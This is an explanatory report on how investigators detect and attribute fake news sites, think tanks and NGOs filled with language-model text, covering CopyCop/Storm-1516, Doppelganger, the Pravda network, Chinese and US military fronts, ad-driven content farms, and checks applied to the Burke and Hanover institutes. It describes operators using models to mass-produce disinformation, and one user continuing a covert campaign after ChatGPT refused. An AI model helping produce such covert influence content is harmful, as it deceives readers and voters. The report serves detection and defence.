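# Detecting and attributing fake news outlets, think tanks and NGOs built with language models

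## What has to be detected

Fake news outlets, think tanks and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) pass for independent while hiding who runs or pays for them. States use them to sway opinion abroad, political consultants use them in elections, and advertising businesses build lookalikes of newspapers to earn money from visits. The idea is older than the web. *How Journalists Become an Unwitting Cog in the Influence Machine* (Wanless and Walters, 2020) recounts how the KGB, the Soviet security service, planted a story in a small Indian publication in 1983 that implicated the United States in the emergence of AIDS. Soviet news outlets did not run it until 1985, after which it spread fast. Investigators use the term "laundering" for passing a message through seemingly independent outlets so that its source is lost.

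Fake news outlets, think tanks and NGOs are now easier to fill with text, because a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can write a plausible article in seconds and then rewrite it in another language. In April 2023 analysts at NewsGuard, a US company that rates the reliability of news sites, found 49 sites that seemed to be mostly or entirely machine-written, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *The rise of AI-generated news websites*. By March 2026 NewsGuard had counted 3,006 and was finding 300 to 500 new ones a month (NewsGuard, 2026).

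Investigators want to detect and attribute these sites. Detection means finding them. Attribution means naming the operator (the person or organisation that runs them) or the sponsor, with a stated degree of confidence.

### Four kinds of body

A front organisation is a body that presents itself as independent while concealing who controls or pays for it. Facebook's *August 2020 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2020) describes a network of pages, aimed mainly at Venezuela, some of which posed as civic organisations. Facebook traced the network to CLS Strategies, a US communications firm. A more recent example is the International Burke Institute, a supposed research centre that appears to be central to a Russian operation, according to Brandt's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*.

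A fake outlet is a website that poses as a news organisation but has no real newsroom or hides its real operator. The Kalamazoo Beacon, in Michigan, is a small example. Huo (2026), reporting for NPR in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, found that it had published 16 stories, all about a single Democratic candidate for Congress, although its source code described it as covering Kalamazoo and southwest Michigan. Some operators, such as the Russian network CopyCop, run many of these sites.

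An impersonation site copies the name or look of a real organisation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a site posing as the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, where people report online fraud. Scammers, very likely in Cambodia, used it to target people who had already lost money to a scam, and the button for filing a complaint led to a Telegram account. An investigator can compare an impersonation site with the original, but the Kalamazoo Beacon has no original to compare it with.

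An AI content farm publishes mostly machine-written articles without saying so, usually for advertising income. In October 2025, one called "News 24" ran a false story that Coca-Cola had threatened to drop its Super Bowl sponsorship over the choice of halftime performer. Coca-Cola does not sponsor the Super Bowl. NewsGuard found ads for large brands on the page, including Expedia and AT&T.

The categories overlap. Of the 3,006 content farms NewsGuard has identified, 358 (about 12%) belong to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian influence operation, meaning an organised attempt to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it. Many of its sites look like local newspapers, so they are also fake outlets.

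The counts also depend heavily on definitions. For its 2026 count, NewsGuard required that a detection tool find a substantial share of AI text, that the site not clearly disclose this, and that an average reader would assume human authors. The company's public tracker adds a fourth condition, a lack of significant human oversight. *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026) reports more than 15,000 sites in French alone by July 2026. Growth of a few hundred sites a month cannot explain the gap between this figure and NewsGuard's, so the two counts must differ in what they include or in how thorough the search was.

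### Three separate questions

Three separate questions are easy to confuse: whether the body hides who runs it, whether a machine wrote its text, and whether anyone can name the operator. An article can read like ChatGPT without the site being a front, and a site can be a front without the Russians being behind it.

Whether a site hides its operator, whether a language model wrote its articles, and whether anyone has identified the operator are separate questions. A mining company might secretly pay for a site called the Harrow Valley Courier, hire two local reporters to write it, and then be exposed by a leaked invoice. If the company had used a language model instead of the reporters, it would have concealed its role just as much. If the invoice had never leaked, the Courier would still be a front written by humans, but nobody could say who was behind it. If the company had printed its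 own name at the top of every page, the Courier would be a company newsletter, whoever or whatever wrote it.

A site's operator can be unknown without having hidden anything. For example, a football fan might post lower-league results, let a model write the match reports and never think to add an "about" page. Outsiders don't know who the fan is, but the fan has not tried to conceal it or pretended to be a newsroom. A careless investigator could easily count this site as a front.

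Real cases differ in whether the text is machine-written and whether the owner is hidden. Three brothers openly own Brown Brothers Media. *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) describes how the company bought established publications and flooded them with thousands of machine-written articles a month, some under the names of fake writers. In 2025 the company claimed more than 50 million page views a month. Thirteen days after the exposé, Harrison Dupré and Christian reported that it had halted publishing, at least for the time being. The Kalamazoo Beacon is the reverse case, because its operator is plainly concealed and NPR could not find them.

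The third question also allows partial answers. The Beacon is one of 37 related websites that the digital security firm VisionHeight had identified. Investigators call a set of sites a cluster when they judge that the sites have the same operator, and they can be right about a cluster for years without being able to name the operator.

### What a website is made of

A fake outlet needs the same few things as any other website, and most of them leave a public trace.

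The domain is the name that readers type into a browser. An operator rents it, usually by the year, from a registrar, a company accredited to sell such names. The registrar keeps a record that anyone can look up, which lists the registration date, the registrar and, in principle, the holder's name and contact details. Privacy rules and privacy services now hide most holders' details, but the date usually remains visible, and a recent date can cast doubt on a newspaper's claim to decades of local reporting.

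The site's files sit on a hosting server, an always-online computer where the operator rents space. Other computers reach the server through its IP address, which works much like a telephone number. Two sites at one IP address may have the same operator, but they may just as easily share only a cheap hosting company, since a single server can hold thousands of unrelated sites.

Many sites use a content delivery network, such as Cloudflare, which keeps copies of pages on machines around the world and sends each reader the nearest copy. This makes pages load faster and helps fend off attacks. It also hides one of the more useful clues, the hosting server's address, because an outsider who looks up the site's IP address finds the delivery network's instead.

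A security certificate is a file that lets a browser check that it has reached the genuine domain and encrypt the connection. One certificate can cover several domains, and issuers record nearly all certificates in public logs. A site template is a ready-made design for a site's layout, menus and typefaces. An operator with fifty newspapers will seldom design each one separately, but popular templates have so many honest users that a shared one proves little by itself.

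### Peace Data

In 2020 the Internet Research Agency, the Russian "troll farm" that ran fake American accounts during the 2016 US election, was behind an outlet called Peace Data. The outlet shows how much labour a convincing front took before language models were in common use.

Peace Data posed as a non-profit news organisation covering war, corruption and human rights in English and Arabic. *IRA Again* (Nimmo, François and colleagues, 2020), written for Graphika, a firm that maps online networks, gives the fullest account. The domain was registered on 6 February 2020, but the oldest articles on the site had upload dates from 11 December 2019. The operators probably started on a second domain, Peace Monitor, and moved the articles across. That domain was created on 10 December 2019 and later redirected visitors to Peace Data.

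The operators invented staff and gave them accounts on Facebook, Twitter and LinkedIn. Graphika judged with high confidence that the faces of six editors and colleagues were made by a generative adversarial network, an early type of image-generating AI. When the six portraits were overlaid, their eyes lined up. One of the personas tweeted only from Monday to Friday, within a roughly eight-hour shift.

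The operators also needed articles, which were harder to get. At first they copied them, mainly from left-wing and anti-Western sites, so Peace Data had content and a political slant before it approached any writers. From mid-March 2020 it published original English articles by freelancers, and by August these made up most of its English output. In all, the site carried more than 500 articles in English and 200 in Arabic. The fake editors found writers through private messages and job sites. One advertisement offered a fixed $75 an article and asked for at least ten freelancers "with the lowest rates". Writers who spoke to Reuters for *Duped by Russia, freelancers ensnared in disinformation campaign* (2020) had received $100 to $250 an article, paid promptly. At those prices, a hundred commissioned articles cost $7,500 to $25,000.

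Peace Data paid for fluent English and for the cover of writers who did not know whom they were working for. More than twenty journalists learned on 1 September 2020 that it was a Russian operation. One was Laura Walters, who co-wrote the Carnegie Endowment article on the affair. Her piece for Peace Data was about Chinese political influence in New Zealand and mentioned Russia's interference in the 2016 election. The site's supposed communications manager, "Alice Schultz", thanked her warmly and deplored the meddling of "totalitarian countries like China (or Russia)". Other writers found the editing heavier. One told Reuters that the editors kept asking for more politics "with a particular spin".

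Hired writers were also a liability. Nimmo and colleagues point out that they helped the operation avoid basic language errors but were also witnesses who could describe how it worked. Several did so to reporters within days of the exposure. An operator who gets the same articles from a language model has no such witnesses, which may matter more than saving on fees.

As far as the public record shows, Peace Data was not detected through its articles. Facebook's automated systems had already disabled some of the fake accounts, but its investigation began with an FBI tip about activity elsewhere. According to Slate's *Peace Data, an apparent Russian disinformation outlet, tried to recruit me*, Twitter attributed the site only to "Russian state actors", while Facebook attributed it to the Internet Research Agency. Someone signing as an associate editor denied everything in an email to Reuters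 and declined to speak by phone or video.

Peace Data became famous because of who ran it, but hardly anyone read it despite all this effort. Wanless and Walters found that 96% of the 323 articles for which they examined sharing figures had fewer than a hundred shares. Facebook counted about 14,000 followers, only some 200 of them on the English page, and $480 in advertising spending. In the same month's report, it put the CLS Strategies network at about 509,000 followers on Facebook and $3.6 million in advertising spending.

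### Who does the detecting

Government agencies can see evidence that outsiders can't, because they have intelligence sources and can compel companies to hand over records. The FBI's tip on Peace Data is an example. But agencies seldom publish their evidence, and their interest shifts with politics. In February 2025, for example, US Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. Social media platforms can see logins, advertising payments and links between accounts, but only on their own services.

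Academics can publish their methods in full, but they often depend on others for data. Stanford Internet Observatory's *A US PR Firm Steps Into Contested Elections* relied on data from Facebook, which shared part of the CLS Strategies network five days before removing it.

Journalists can interview people involved with a suspect outlet. Reuters interviewed six of Peace Data's writers, and former insiders talked to the reporters investigating Brown Brothers Media. For the Kalamazoo Beacon, Huo read the site's articles and source code and contacted a candidate the site promoted and the House Democrats' campaign committee, both of whom denied involvement. Even this thorough investigation did not identify the operator, since a reporter cannot subpoena a domain registrar.

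Threat-intelligence firms, which track hostile activity online for paying clients, watch many sites over long periods and often receive data from platforms, as Graphika did before the Peace Data takedown. They also have a commercial interest in what they publish. Graphika offers its Peace Data report free to readers who leave their contact details and agree to hear from the company. NewsGuard, which does related work, licenses its list of content farms to advertisers and technology companies, and Pangram Labs, which supplies the detector behind the list, sells AI detection, so both benefit when the count rises. The count may still be accurate, and NewsGuard's analysts check the detector's results to remove false positives, but researchers have to ask the company for the full list before they can check it themselves. Commercial funding does give some independence. Sofia Rubinson of NewsGuard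 told a Penn State podcast that being a private company had partly protected it from the political attacks on organisations that had worked with government.

AI companies are the newest source of evidence, and the most unusual, because they can read what an operator asked the model to do. OpenAI linked one set of accounts to mainland China partly because their users, who claimed to work for a Hong Kong firm, typed in the simplified characters used on the mainland. Brandt, who formerly directed the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, argues that AI companies should publish such findings as routinely as social media companies do. But these companies are reporting on abuse of their own products, and only those products, so they miss operators who run models on their own computers. In one case, ChatGPT refused to help a user connected with Chinese law enforcement plan a covert campaign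 against Japan's prime minister. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

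## Networks of fake news sites on record

Investigators have exposed networks of fake outlets run from Russia, China and the United States, along with thousands of machine-written sites that exist mainly to carry advertising. These networks are hard to rank by size because some researchers count websites and others count the false stories on them. Both counts are available for CopyCop, the best-documented Russian network.

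### CopyCop

Researchers at Clemson University first spotted the operation in late 2023. It had been active since at least that August, according to VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign online interference. One early site, DC Weekly, reportedly belonged to John Mark Dougan, a former American police officer who lives in Russia. After the *New York Times* wrote about a batch of new sites, Dougan said he owned them but denied they were part of a Russian operation, according to the threat-intelligence firm Recorded Future (2024). Hock (2026) reported in *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation “Storm-1516”* that hacked files show a Russian think tank financing his work.

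Recorded Future treats CopyCop and Storm-1516, Microsoft's name, as the same operation. VIGINUM separates them, according to *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026), a study by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab). VIGINUM uses CopyCop for Dougan's set of websites and Storm-1516 for one of several Russian operations that use them. The number of CopyCop sites therefore doesn't show how many campaigns Storm-1516 has run. A campaign is usually one false story, together with the sites, videos and social media accounts that spread it.

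The network grew quickly in 2025. In February Recorded Future reported 94 sites aimed at Germany's federal election. By September, when it published *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), it had found at least 200 more. Of these, 141 posed as French news outlets and 35 were aimed at Americans. Others included a supposed independence movement in Alberta and a fake fact-checking service called Truefact, with pages in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili. Recorded Future gives the year's total as over 300, but its own minimum figures add up to 294 and seem to count nine subdomains of Truefact as nine sites. A subdomain is a prefix on an existing web address and costs almost nothing to add. "About 300" is a fair total, but not all of those sites are separate outlets.

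Most of these sites only republish ordinary news. The operators registered all 35 American domains on 29 January 2025 and filled them with newspaper and tabloid articles that a language model had rewritten, with sections for entertainment, lifestyle and technology. When the operators have a false story to plant, they publish it on one or two of the sites as an "exclusive" or an "investigation", and friendly social media accounts share the link. By September 2025, only six of the 35 sites had carried one of CopyCop's own stories or come up on social media.

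Recorded Future doesn't say why the operators keep so many idle sites. They probably do it partly because a site with months of football results and film reviews looks more like a newspaper than a new one does. Spare sites also help when a registrar or hosting company shuts one down, and they cost almost nothing to keep filled when a model does the rewriting.

The planted stories are tied to current events. In June 2025, days after Ukrainian drones struck Russian airbases, two of the sites, Silver City News and WVAL News, ran an "exclusive" about leaked NATO intelligence on a huge upcoming Russian retaliation. The Silver City version ended with a note that "this rewrite aims to provide a clear and concise summary". Investigators use the term "prompt leak" for instructions to a model, or its replies, left in a published article by mistake. This leak shows that a model rewrote the article,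 but a person may have invented the story. Recorded Future thinks that Dougan or the think tank behind him probably prepares the fabricated material and that the models mainly produce the filler.

The sites can also cite one another as sources. On 27 June 2025 Green Armenia, a site that posed as the country's Green party, accused the French nuclear company Orano of colluding with the US government to bury waste in an Armenian national park. It cited "French media reports", linking to an article that Courrier France 24, another CopyCop site, had published two days earlier.

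### CopyCop in 2026

The site counts for 2026 are less complete. In *Noise Without Effect*, a report for the Finnish company CheckFirst, Marinier and Châtelet (2026) identified at least 72 Storm-1516 sites from November and December 2025. They list 56 aimed at Armenia and 17 that had targeted France's municipal elections. These add up to 73, so one site may be on both lists. NewsGuard's March 2026 count of content farms includes 358 Storm-1516 sites, which is closer to a total for the network, but it leaves out any site without a substantial share of machine-written text. Nobody has said how much these lists overlap.

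Counts of campaigns are easier to follow over time. VIGINUM had documented 77 operations by 5 March 2025 and at least 205 by July 2026, according to InternetUA's *У Франції зафіксували першу російську дезінформаційну атаку на президентські вибори 2027 року* (2026), a Ukrainian report that relies on *Le Figaro* for the later figure. The number documented each month rose from about four to nearly eight, although VIGINUM may also have got better at finding them. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, counted roughly 200 campaigns between August 2023 and April 2026. The two totals are close, but they are not independent, because ISD based its criteria partly on VIGINUM's work.

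Armenia was the main target for more than a year. ISD recorded over 30 campaigns against it between April 2025 and April 2026, more than against any other country, and DFRLab examined 45 that ran up to the parliamentary election of June 2026. Most accused the prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, of corruption, of selling out to Turkey or of betraying Christian tradition. Pashinyan won the election, and within weeks the operators were targeting an American-backed AI data centre in Hrazdan. According to Recorded Future's *CopyCop Targets AI Investment in Armenia* (2026), they published a fake TechCrunch report about an imminent earthquake and a fake Gizmodo report about power cuts. They had registered each lookalike web address three or four days before using it.

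Storm-1516 has also targeted elections in other countries. It was behind one of four foreign operations against France's municipal elections in March 2026, according to an interview published by IRIS (2026), a French think tank. The Gnida Project's *Disinformation update* reports that before Hungary's parliamentary election, the operators bought Facebook adverts that led to fake sites in Hungarian and aimed English-language sites at readers abroad. In the summer they spread false stories about two likely contenders for the French presidency in 2027, Édouard Philippe and Raphaël Glucksmann, some with forged documents and AI-generated voices, according to The Straits Times' *France suspects meddling by Russia in run-up to presidential polls, says source* (2026). DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026) describes four falsehoods they used against the Baltic states in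 the same months, some carried by cloned news sites. According to Hock, they also targeted two German state elections, in Saxony-Anhalt and Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania.

The latest cases date from October and November. Shandra (2026), in *A Russian disinformation campaign cloned Euromaidan Press to blame Ukraine*, reports that a copy of her news site carried a story blaming Ukraine for a Russian strike on the city of Kramatorsk. The evidence for the US midterms is weaker. *Russian Storm-1516 influence operation boosts Trump and GOP, targets Democratic Senate candidates* (YAC News, 2026) describes fabricated claims against three Democrats, but YAC News is a little-known outlet.

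Invented newspapers now appear to matter less to the operation. VIGINUM and ISD both see a shift towards placing fabricated stories in real foreign outlets, which X accounts can then quote as independent reporting. More than half of the 45 Armenian stories that DFRLab studied appeared first in established Turkish outlets. In March 2026, the Turkish site dikGAZETTE falsely reported that Armenia had granted a Turkish builder a 40-year concession over a planned transport corridor. DFRLab found no technical links between the Turkish outlets and did not establish that any of them took part knowingly. If this shift continues, the number of fake sites could fall even as the number of false stories keeps rising.

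### Doppelganger and other fakes under real names

The Doppelganger operation published articles against support for Ukraine on copies of trusted newspapers' websites, using addresses close to the real ones. It had cloned outlets including *Bild* and *The Guardian* by September 2022, when EU DisinfoLab, a research group in Brussels, exposed the operation.

Much of what the public knows about Doppelganger comes from the US Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of Seizure Warrant* (2024), which the FBI used to seize 32 domains. The FBI had obtained internal records of the Social Design Agency, one of the Russian companies that ran the operation for the Kremlin. The operators led readers to the clones through paid influencers, fake profiles and social media adverts, some made with AI tools. No other use of AI appears in the affidavit's summary of the scheme, and the clones date from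 before ChatGPT.

DomainTools' *Doppelgänger / RRN Disinformation Infrastructure Ecosystem 2026* (2026) covers 48 domains, about 60% of which imitate real outlets. The rest are invented titles and a central site called Reliable Recent News. The operators registered the domains in two bursts, in mid-2022 and in September 2024, the month of the seizures. Some sites came back under the same name with a different ending, such as .so in place of .media. DomainTools, a security firm that sells domain data, describes a professional operation that has run continuously into 2026. It gives little evidence for the later years, mostly traces from 2025 in the software behind one site. Novaknown's *Russia Put 906 Fake Reports Under 163 Real News Brands* (2026) says the operation has slowed sharply since 2024.

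Impersonation of real outlets has not slowed, though most of it no longer involves a cloned website. Novaknown's headline figures come from NewsGuard's *Hijacking Trusted Media Brands*, which counts fake reports published under the names of real outlets in 21 countries between March 2023 and September 2026. The operators used Euronews's name most often, 82 times, followed by that of the French newspaper *Libération*, 39 times. They used NewsGuard's own name 25 times. NewsGuard attributes the fakes to the Russian campaigns Doppelganger, Storm-1516 and Matryoshka. Matryoshka mostly posts short videos with a broadcaster's logo and sometimes a reporter's cloned voice.

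NewsGuard found 44 of these fakes between January and June 2025 and 421 in the same months of 2026. It first reported this as a rise of 850%, but later added a note that its 2025 searches had been less rigorous, so the figure may overstate the increase. The total of 906 is safest to read as a minimum. Novaknown says Matryoshka alone puts out about a dozen fake videos a day, which would pass 906 in eleven weeks, so either most of its videos don't use a news brand or NewsGuard has caught only a small part of them.

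### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is bigger and much less inventive. VIGINUM exposed it in 2024 under the name Portal Kombat and traced it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. DFRLab's *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025) found that the network added new sites, countries and languages during 2024.

The Pravda Network's sites publish almost no original writing. Software collects posts from Russian state media and Telegram channels, translates them and publishes them on pages for each country. By March 2026 the network had more than 150 sites and covered more than 80 languages, according to DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026), and its biggest sources were the state agencies TASS and RIA Novosti. This lets Russian outlets under European Union sanctions reach European readers again. ISD counts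 only 87 sites, with 5.8 million articles since 2014. The counts may differ because the network runs on one central domain with dozens of subdomains, and researchers may define a site differently.

The sources of articles are easier to see on the Pravda sites than on CopyCop's. Marinier and Châtelet found that the French edition regularly names the Telegram channel an article came from. A reader who checks the source can see that the material is Russian, but not who runs the site.

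### Two Chinese networks

Paperwall is the larger of the two Chinese networks. The Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reported in February 2024 that it had found at least 123 websites posing as local news outlets in 30 countries across Europe, Asia and Latin America. The lab linked them to a public relations firm in Shenzhen. The sites copied real local news and mixed in press releases, Chinese state media stories and attacks on critics of Beijing. The attacks often disappeared after a while, which makes the network harder to document. Hardly anyone visited the sites, and the Citizen Lab did not present them as the work of language models.

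The second network is small, but it did use language models. In August 2025 Graphika described 11 sites that passed off AI-written summaries and translations of stories from CGTN, China's state broadcaster, as their own work. They published in English, French, Spanish and Vietnamese, and most had started in the first three months of 2025. They posted at the same times as CGTN, to the minute. Graphika didn't name an operator. According to the news site Domino Theory, VIGINUM raised the count to 13 in June 2026 and concluded that CGTN staff ran the sites.

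Language models made it easy to publish the CGTN sites in four languages, but the sites reached few people. Nearly 40% of the likes on their most popular social media posts came from users in Burundi who mainly engage with Chinese content, and *Le Monde* called the operation a failure.

### The US military's fake outlets

Some fake outlets have promoted Western interests as well. *Unheard Voice*, published by Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory in August 2022, describes accounts that had promoted American interests in Central Asia and the Middle East for almost five years. The operators gave invented people AI-generated faces and presented some accounts as independent news outlets. Meta, which had removed the Facebook and Instagram accounts, said that November that individuals associated with the US military were behind them.

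Unlike CopyCop, these fronts were mostly social media accounts and pages, with few websites, and the study came out three months before ChatGPT. The basic deception was the same, though, because readers thought they were following a local news source when a foreign military was behind it. As with CopyCop, the results were poor, and only 19% of the covert accounts had more than 1,000 followers.

### Networks that sell advertising

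Commercial operators publish far more than any government, and often cover politics only because it makes money. NewsGuard counted 3,006 AI content farms in March 2026, more than double the number a year earlier. At the growth rate it reported then, the total would have passed 5,000 by October.

These sites tend to have bland names, such as Times Business News, and publish dozens of articles a day, according to The Decoder's *AI spam websites flood the web with false information*. They make money from automated systems that place adverts without anyone at the brand choosing the page. NewsGuard found adverts for 141 well-known brands on such sites over two months. The sites' output can also serve a government even if nobody planned it. The content farm CitizenWatchReport invented a story that two US senators had spent $814,000 on hotels in Ukraine, and Russian state media spread it in the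 United States.

Facebook is one source of traffic for fake news sites. *Facebook's News Slop Economy* (Lavigne, Desblancs-Patel et al., 2026) maps 340 pages, run largely from Vietnam, that send readers in Canada, the United States, Britain and Europe to sites with invented news. The pages have published 355,296 posts since 2025 and drawn more than 95 million reactions, comments and shares. The median page has 11,000 followers, compared with about 14,000 for the whole Facebook operation of Peace Data, the Russian front of 2020.

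The operators reuse one story template for different public figures, including politicians from opposing parties, which is good evidence that they care about clicks and not about who wins elections. Lavigne and colleagues checked 5,894 posts from the pages about Canadian news and found that 54% were false or unsupported. A typical one attached an invented quotation or statistic to a real event.

### The networks side by side

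| Network | First exposed by | Size | Languages or audience | What it published | Did models write it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CopyCop | Clemson University, 2023 | About 300 sites found in 2025 | English, French, German, Armenian, Turkish, Swahili and others | Rewritten news and a few fabricated stories | Most of the filler |
| Doppelganger | EU DisinfoLab, 2022 | 32 domains seized in 2024 | Mainly Germany, France and the US | Copies of real newspapers | Not shown; AI made some adverts |
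| Pravda network | VIGINUM, 2024 | 87 or more than 150 sites | More than 80 languages | Russian state media and Telegram posts | No, but software translates it |
| Paperwall | Citizen Lab, 2024 | At least 123 sites | 30 countries | Copied local news, press releases, Chinese state media | Not shown |
| CGTN sites | Graphika, 2025 | 11 sites, later 13 | English, French, Spanish, Vietnamese | CGTN stories, reworded | Yes |
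| US military fronts | Graphika and Stanford, 2022 | Mostly social media accounts | Central Asia and the Middle East | Pro-American news and commentary | Not shown; AI made some faces |
| AI content farms | NewsGuard, 2023 | 3,006 sites in March 2026 | Many countries | Anything that attracts adverts | Yes, by definition |
| Vietnam-run pages | Canadian researchers, 2026 | 340 Facebook pages | Canada, the US, Britain, Europe | Invented news about politics, celebrities and sport | Yes |

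### What the record misses

The table lists only networks that have been detected, and operators who make many similar sites are the easiest to detect. An investigator who finds one CopyCop newspaper can look for others with the same design or server, but this method doesn't work when a sponsor pays for a single, well-run outlet.

Even with CopyCop, the matching is incomplete. DFRLab looked for technical links among twelve websites that researchers had associated with Storm-1516. It linked ten of them to one another but found no links to the other two. Either those two belong to someone else and the published lists contain mistakes, or they belong to CopyCop and a purely technical search would have missed them. Idle sites are harder still to find. Recorded Future discovered the website of a fake French royalist party, dating from August 2024, only because it shared a server with sites the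 firm already knew about. In September 2025 the firm could find no mention of the site anywhere.

The record also depends on who is looking, and where. Most of the organisations in the table are American or European, and they watch mainly for Russian and Chinese operations aimed at the West. The American operation became public after Twitter and Meta gave researchers the data. A government that runs fake newspapers for its own citizens, in a language that few of these researchers read, is much less likely to be exposed by them. So the table can't show whether Russia runs more fake outlets than other countries, or how many more.

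## Fake think tanks, research centres and NGOs, and how to check one

A fake think tank is usually a single website, with no sister sites that could expose it. But it has to make more claims about itself than a fake local newspaper does. It needs experts, an address, some account of its funding and published research, and outsiders can check all of these with a search engine, a few public registers and some emails.

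### The four checks

The people listed as staff or experts are the quickest to check. An investigator picks several names, finds their contact details on their employers' own websites, and asks whether they know about the listing and who approached them. The investigator can also search for obituaries, in case any of them have died. More emails are needed when fewer of the names are false. If half the people listed never agreed to be there, and everyone replies, an investigator who writes to five has a 97% chance of reaching at least one of them. If only one in ten never agreed, the chance is 41%.

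A think tank that employs people or rents an office is normally registered somewhere as a company, charity or association, and many countries let anyone search the register. It helps to check the website's terms of use and privacy policy, which usually give the registered name and the country whose law applies. A match proves little by itself, because registering a company is cheap and the street address may be a rented mailbox.

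Funding is harder to check. Some think tanks publish their accounts and name their donors. Most American charities file a yearly tax return that anyone can read, though they can usually keep donors' names out of the public copy. The United States, Britain and Australia also keep public registers of people and firms who do political work for foreign governments.

The last step is to examine the published work. Searching online for a distinctive sentence takes seconds and often finds the original if the text was copied. An investigator can also check whether the supposed author works on the subject and whether the footnoted sources support the text.

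An investigator should save copies of the site before writing to anyone, because in two of the cases below the site's pages changed within two weeks of the first reports.

A genuine organisation can fail these checks. A neighbourhood campaign group, for example, may have no legal form, no financial accounts and volunteers who leave no trace online. Passing them is also weak evidence that an organisation is genuine, because anyone with enough money can hire real people and register a real company.

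### The International Burke Institute

The International Burke Institute fails checks on both its people and its published work, and either one would have been enough to expose it. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), the company instead found the institute while investigating social media posts that users, very likely in Russia, had written with ChatGPT. Many of the posts promoted the institute.

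The institute's website gave a street address in Israel and a long list of experts that included Noam Chomsky and Francis Fukuyama. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (2026) that two others on the list, Shlomo Avineri and Jiang Ping, had died before the institute existed. Susan Ariel Aaronson, a professor at George Washington University, told him that she had no connection with the institute, although it listed her as an expert and offered one of her articles for download. Brandt, who works at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, reports that the list included at least three of the Council's current and former experts, none of whom had heard of the institute. The site also named UNICEF as a partner, which UNICEF denied.

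OpenAI looked at 36 articles that the Burke Institute's site linked to its experts and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet. At that rate, checking two articles at random would almost certainly have turned up at least one copy. Some also had the wrong author. Three researchers at the Migration Policy Institute, Meghan Benton, Natalia Banulescu-Bogdan and Kate Hooper, had written one on migration governance. The site credited it to Kate Howell, an Australian professor of food science, and used a photo of her from a 2017 speaker page. A person or program looking for Kate Hooper probably found Howell instead. After OpenAI published its findings, the credit on the site changed to Hooper.

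The material that did look home-made was mostly country reports based on a "sovereignty index", meant to measure how independent each state is. OpenAI describes the index as a way to praise Russia and disparage Western countries. The slant doesn't always show in the scores. The United States had the highest sovereignty score in the world in one report, but the text included an accusation that Donald Trump had given some of that autonomy away in Beijing.

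The institute denies being fake. In a statement reported by *The Jerusalem Post*, it said that it operates in Israel, publishes original research and keeps an open-access library of scholars' work "with full source attribution". Replying to a *Le Monde* story about OpenAI's findings, it argued that third-party citations of its work or index are not evidence of "cooperation, coordination, funding, or a common underlying purpose".

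Both points have some merit. A library could explain why Aaronson's article was on the site under her own name, and it might even explain the dead scholars, if the site had called them authors instead of experts. But it doesn't explain why a migration study appeared under a food scientist's name. Russian accounts could also promote an institute without its knowledge. But as Brandt points out, the reply to *Le Monde* was unsigned and did not address UNICEF's denial, and the institute names no founder or leader.

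So the checks show that the institute misled its readers, but not that Russians ran it. The evidence that they did is mostly OpenAI's account data, which outsiders can't examine, and some language slips in the articles. OpenAI also found signs that a handful of real people in Israel had represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions, but could not determine how they were connected to the operators. With these people and the street address, the institute would probably have passed a quick check of its legal body. Neither OpenAI nor Quiroz-Gutierrez traced the money.

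According to Meta, whose findings Brandt describes, the operators also tried to plant fabricated papers by invented authors on genuine academic hosting platforms. This would have made the published work harder to check, because an investigator who looked up one of those authors would have found what seemed to be an independent publication record.

The site's age was another warning sign. The domain was registered in February 2025, and Quiroz-Gutierrez found no published content in archived copies from before October that year. But OpenAI's sample includes articles dated September. The operators may have backdated them, or the archive, which saves pages only occasionally, may have missed them.

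### The Hanover Institute

The Hanover Institute for Public Policy published 124 reports on Israel and the Palestinians between 6 and 14 August 2026, according to The Guardian's *Fake US thinktank set up and funded by Israel* (2026). They came to more than 560,000 words, which would have been very expensive to produce before language models. The reports have no bylines and the site names no staff or experts, real or invented, so a reader has no named person to contact.

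The Guardian reported that the institute apparently does not exist as a legal entity anywhere and has no physical address. Its terms of use are subject to the law of "the state in which the Institute is established", but the site never identifies that state.

The reports make a better first impression, citing the World Bank, UN agencies, Amnesty International and the text of the Genocide Convention. Alice Lee, an analyst at NewsGuard, told Responsible Statecraft that Hanover's site was "a perfect mimicry of a typical credible American think tank". Responsible Statecraft is the magazine of the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank often critical of US support for Israel. Nick Cleveland-Stout, who reported on Hanover for the magazine, told The Guardian that the site impressed him at first, but that much of it made no sense when he read on.

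The weakness is easiest to see across several reports. The Guardian found one study, of antisemitic comments on the Facebook pages of British, French and German media outlets, cited 454 times in 88 of the 124 reports, including reports on land registration in the occupied territories and on the death toll in Gaza. In 55 reports, casualty or aid figures came with the caveat that the source was "a party to the events". The writers applied this caveat to Israeli and Palestinian counts alike. It is reasonable in any single report, but repeating it this often leaves the impression that nobody can establish much about Gaza.

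The Hanover Institute for Public Policy also claims to have done original research. Its *We Read the 36 Most-Watched Israel-Gaza Explainers* (2026) is labelled a "first-party study" and covers how popular videos describe the war. The study doesn't name its authors, so readers can't find out who watched the videos or ask how they judged them.

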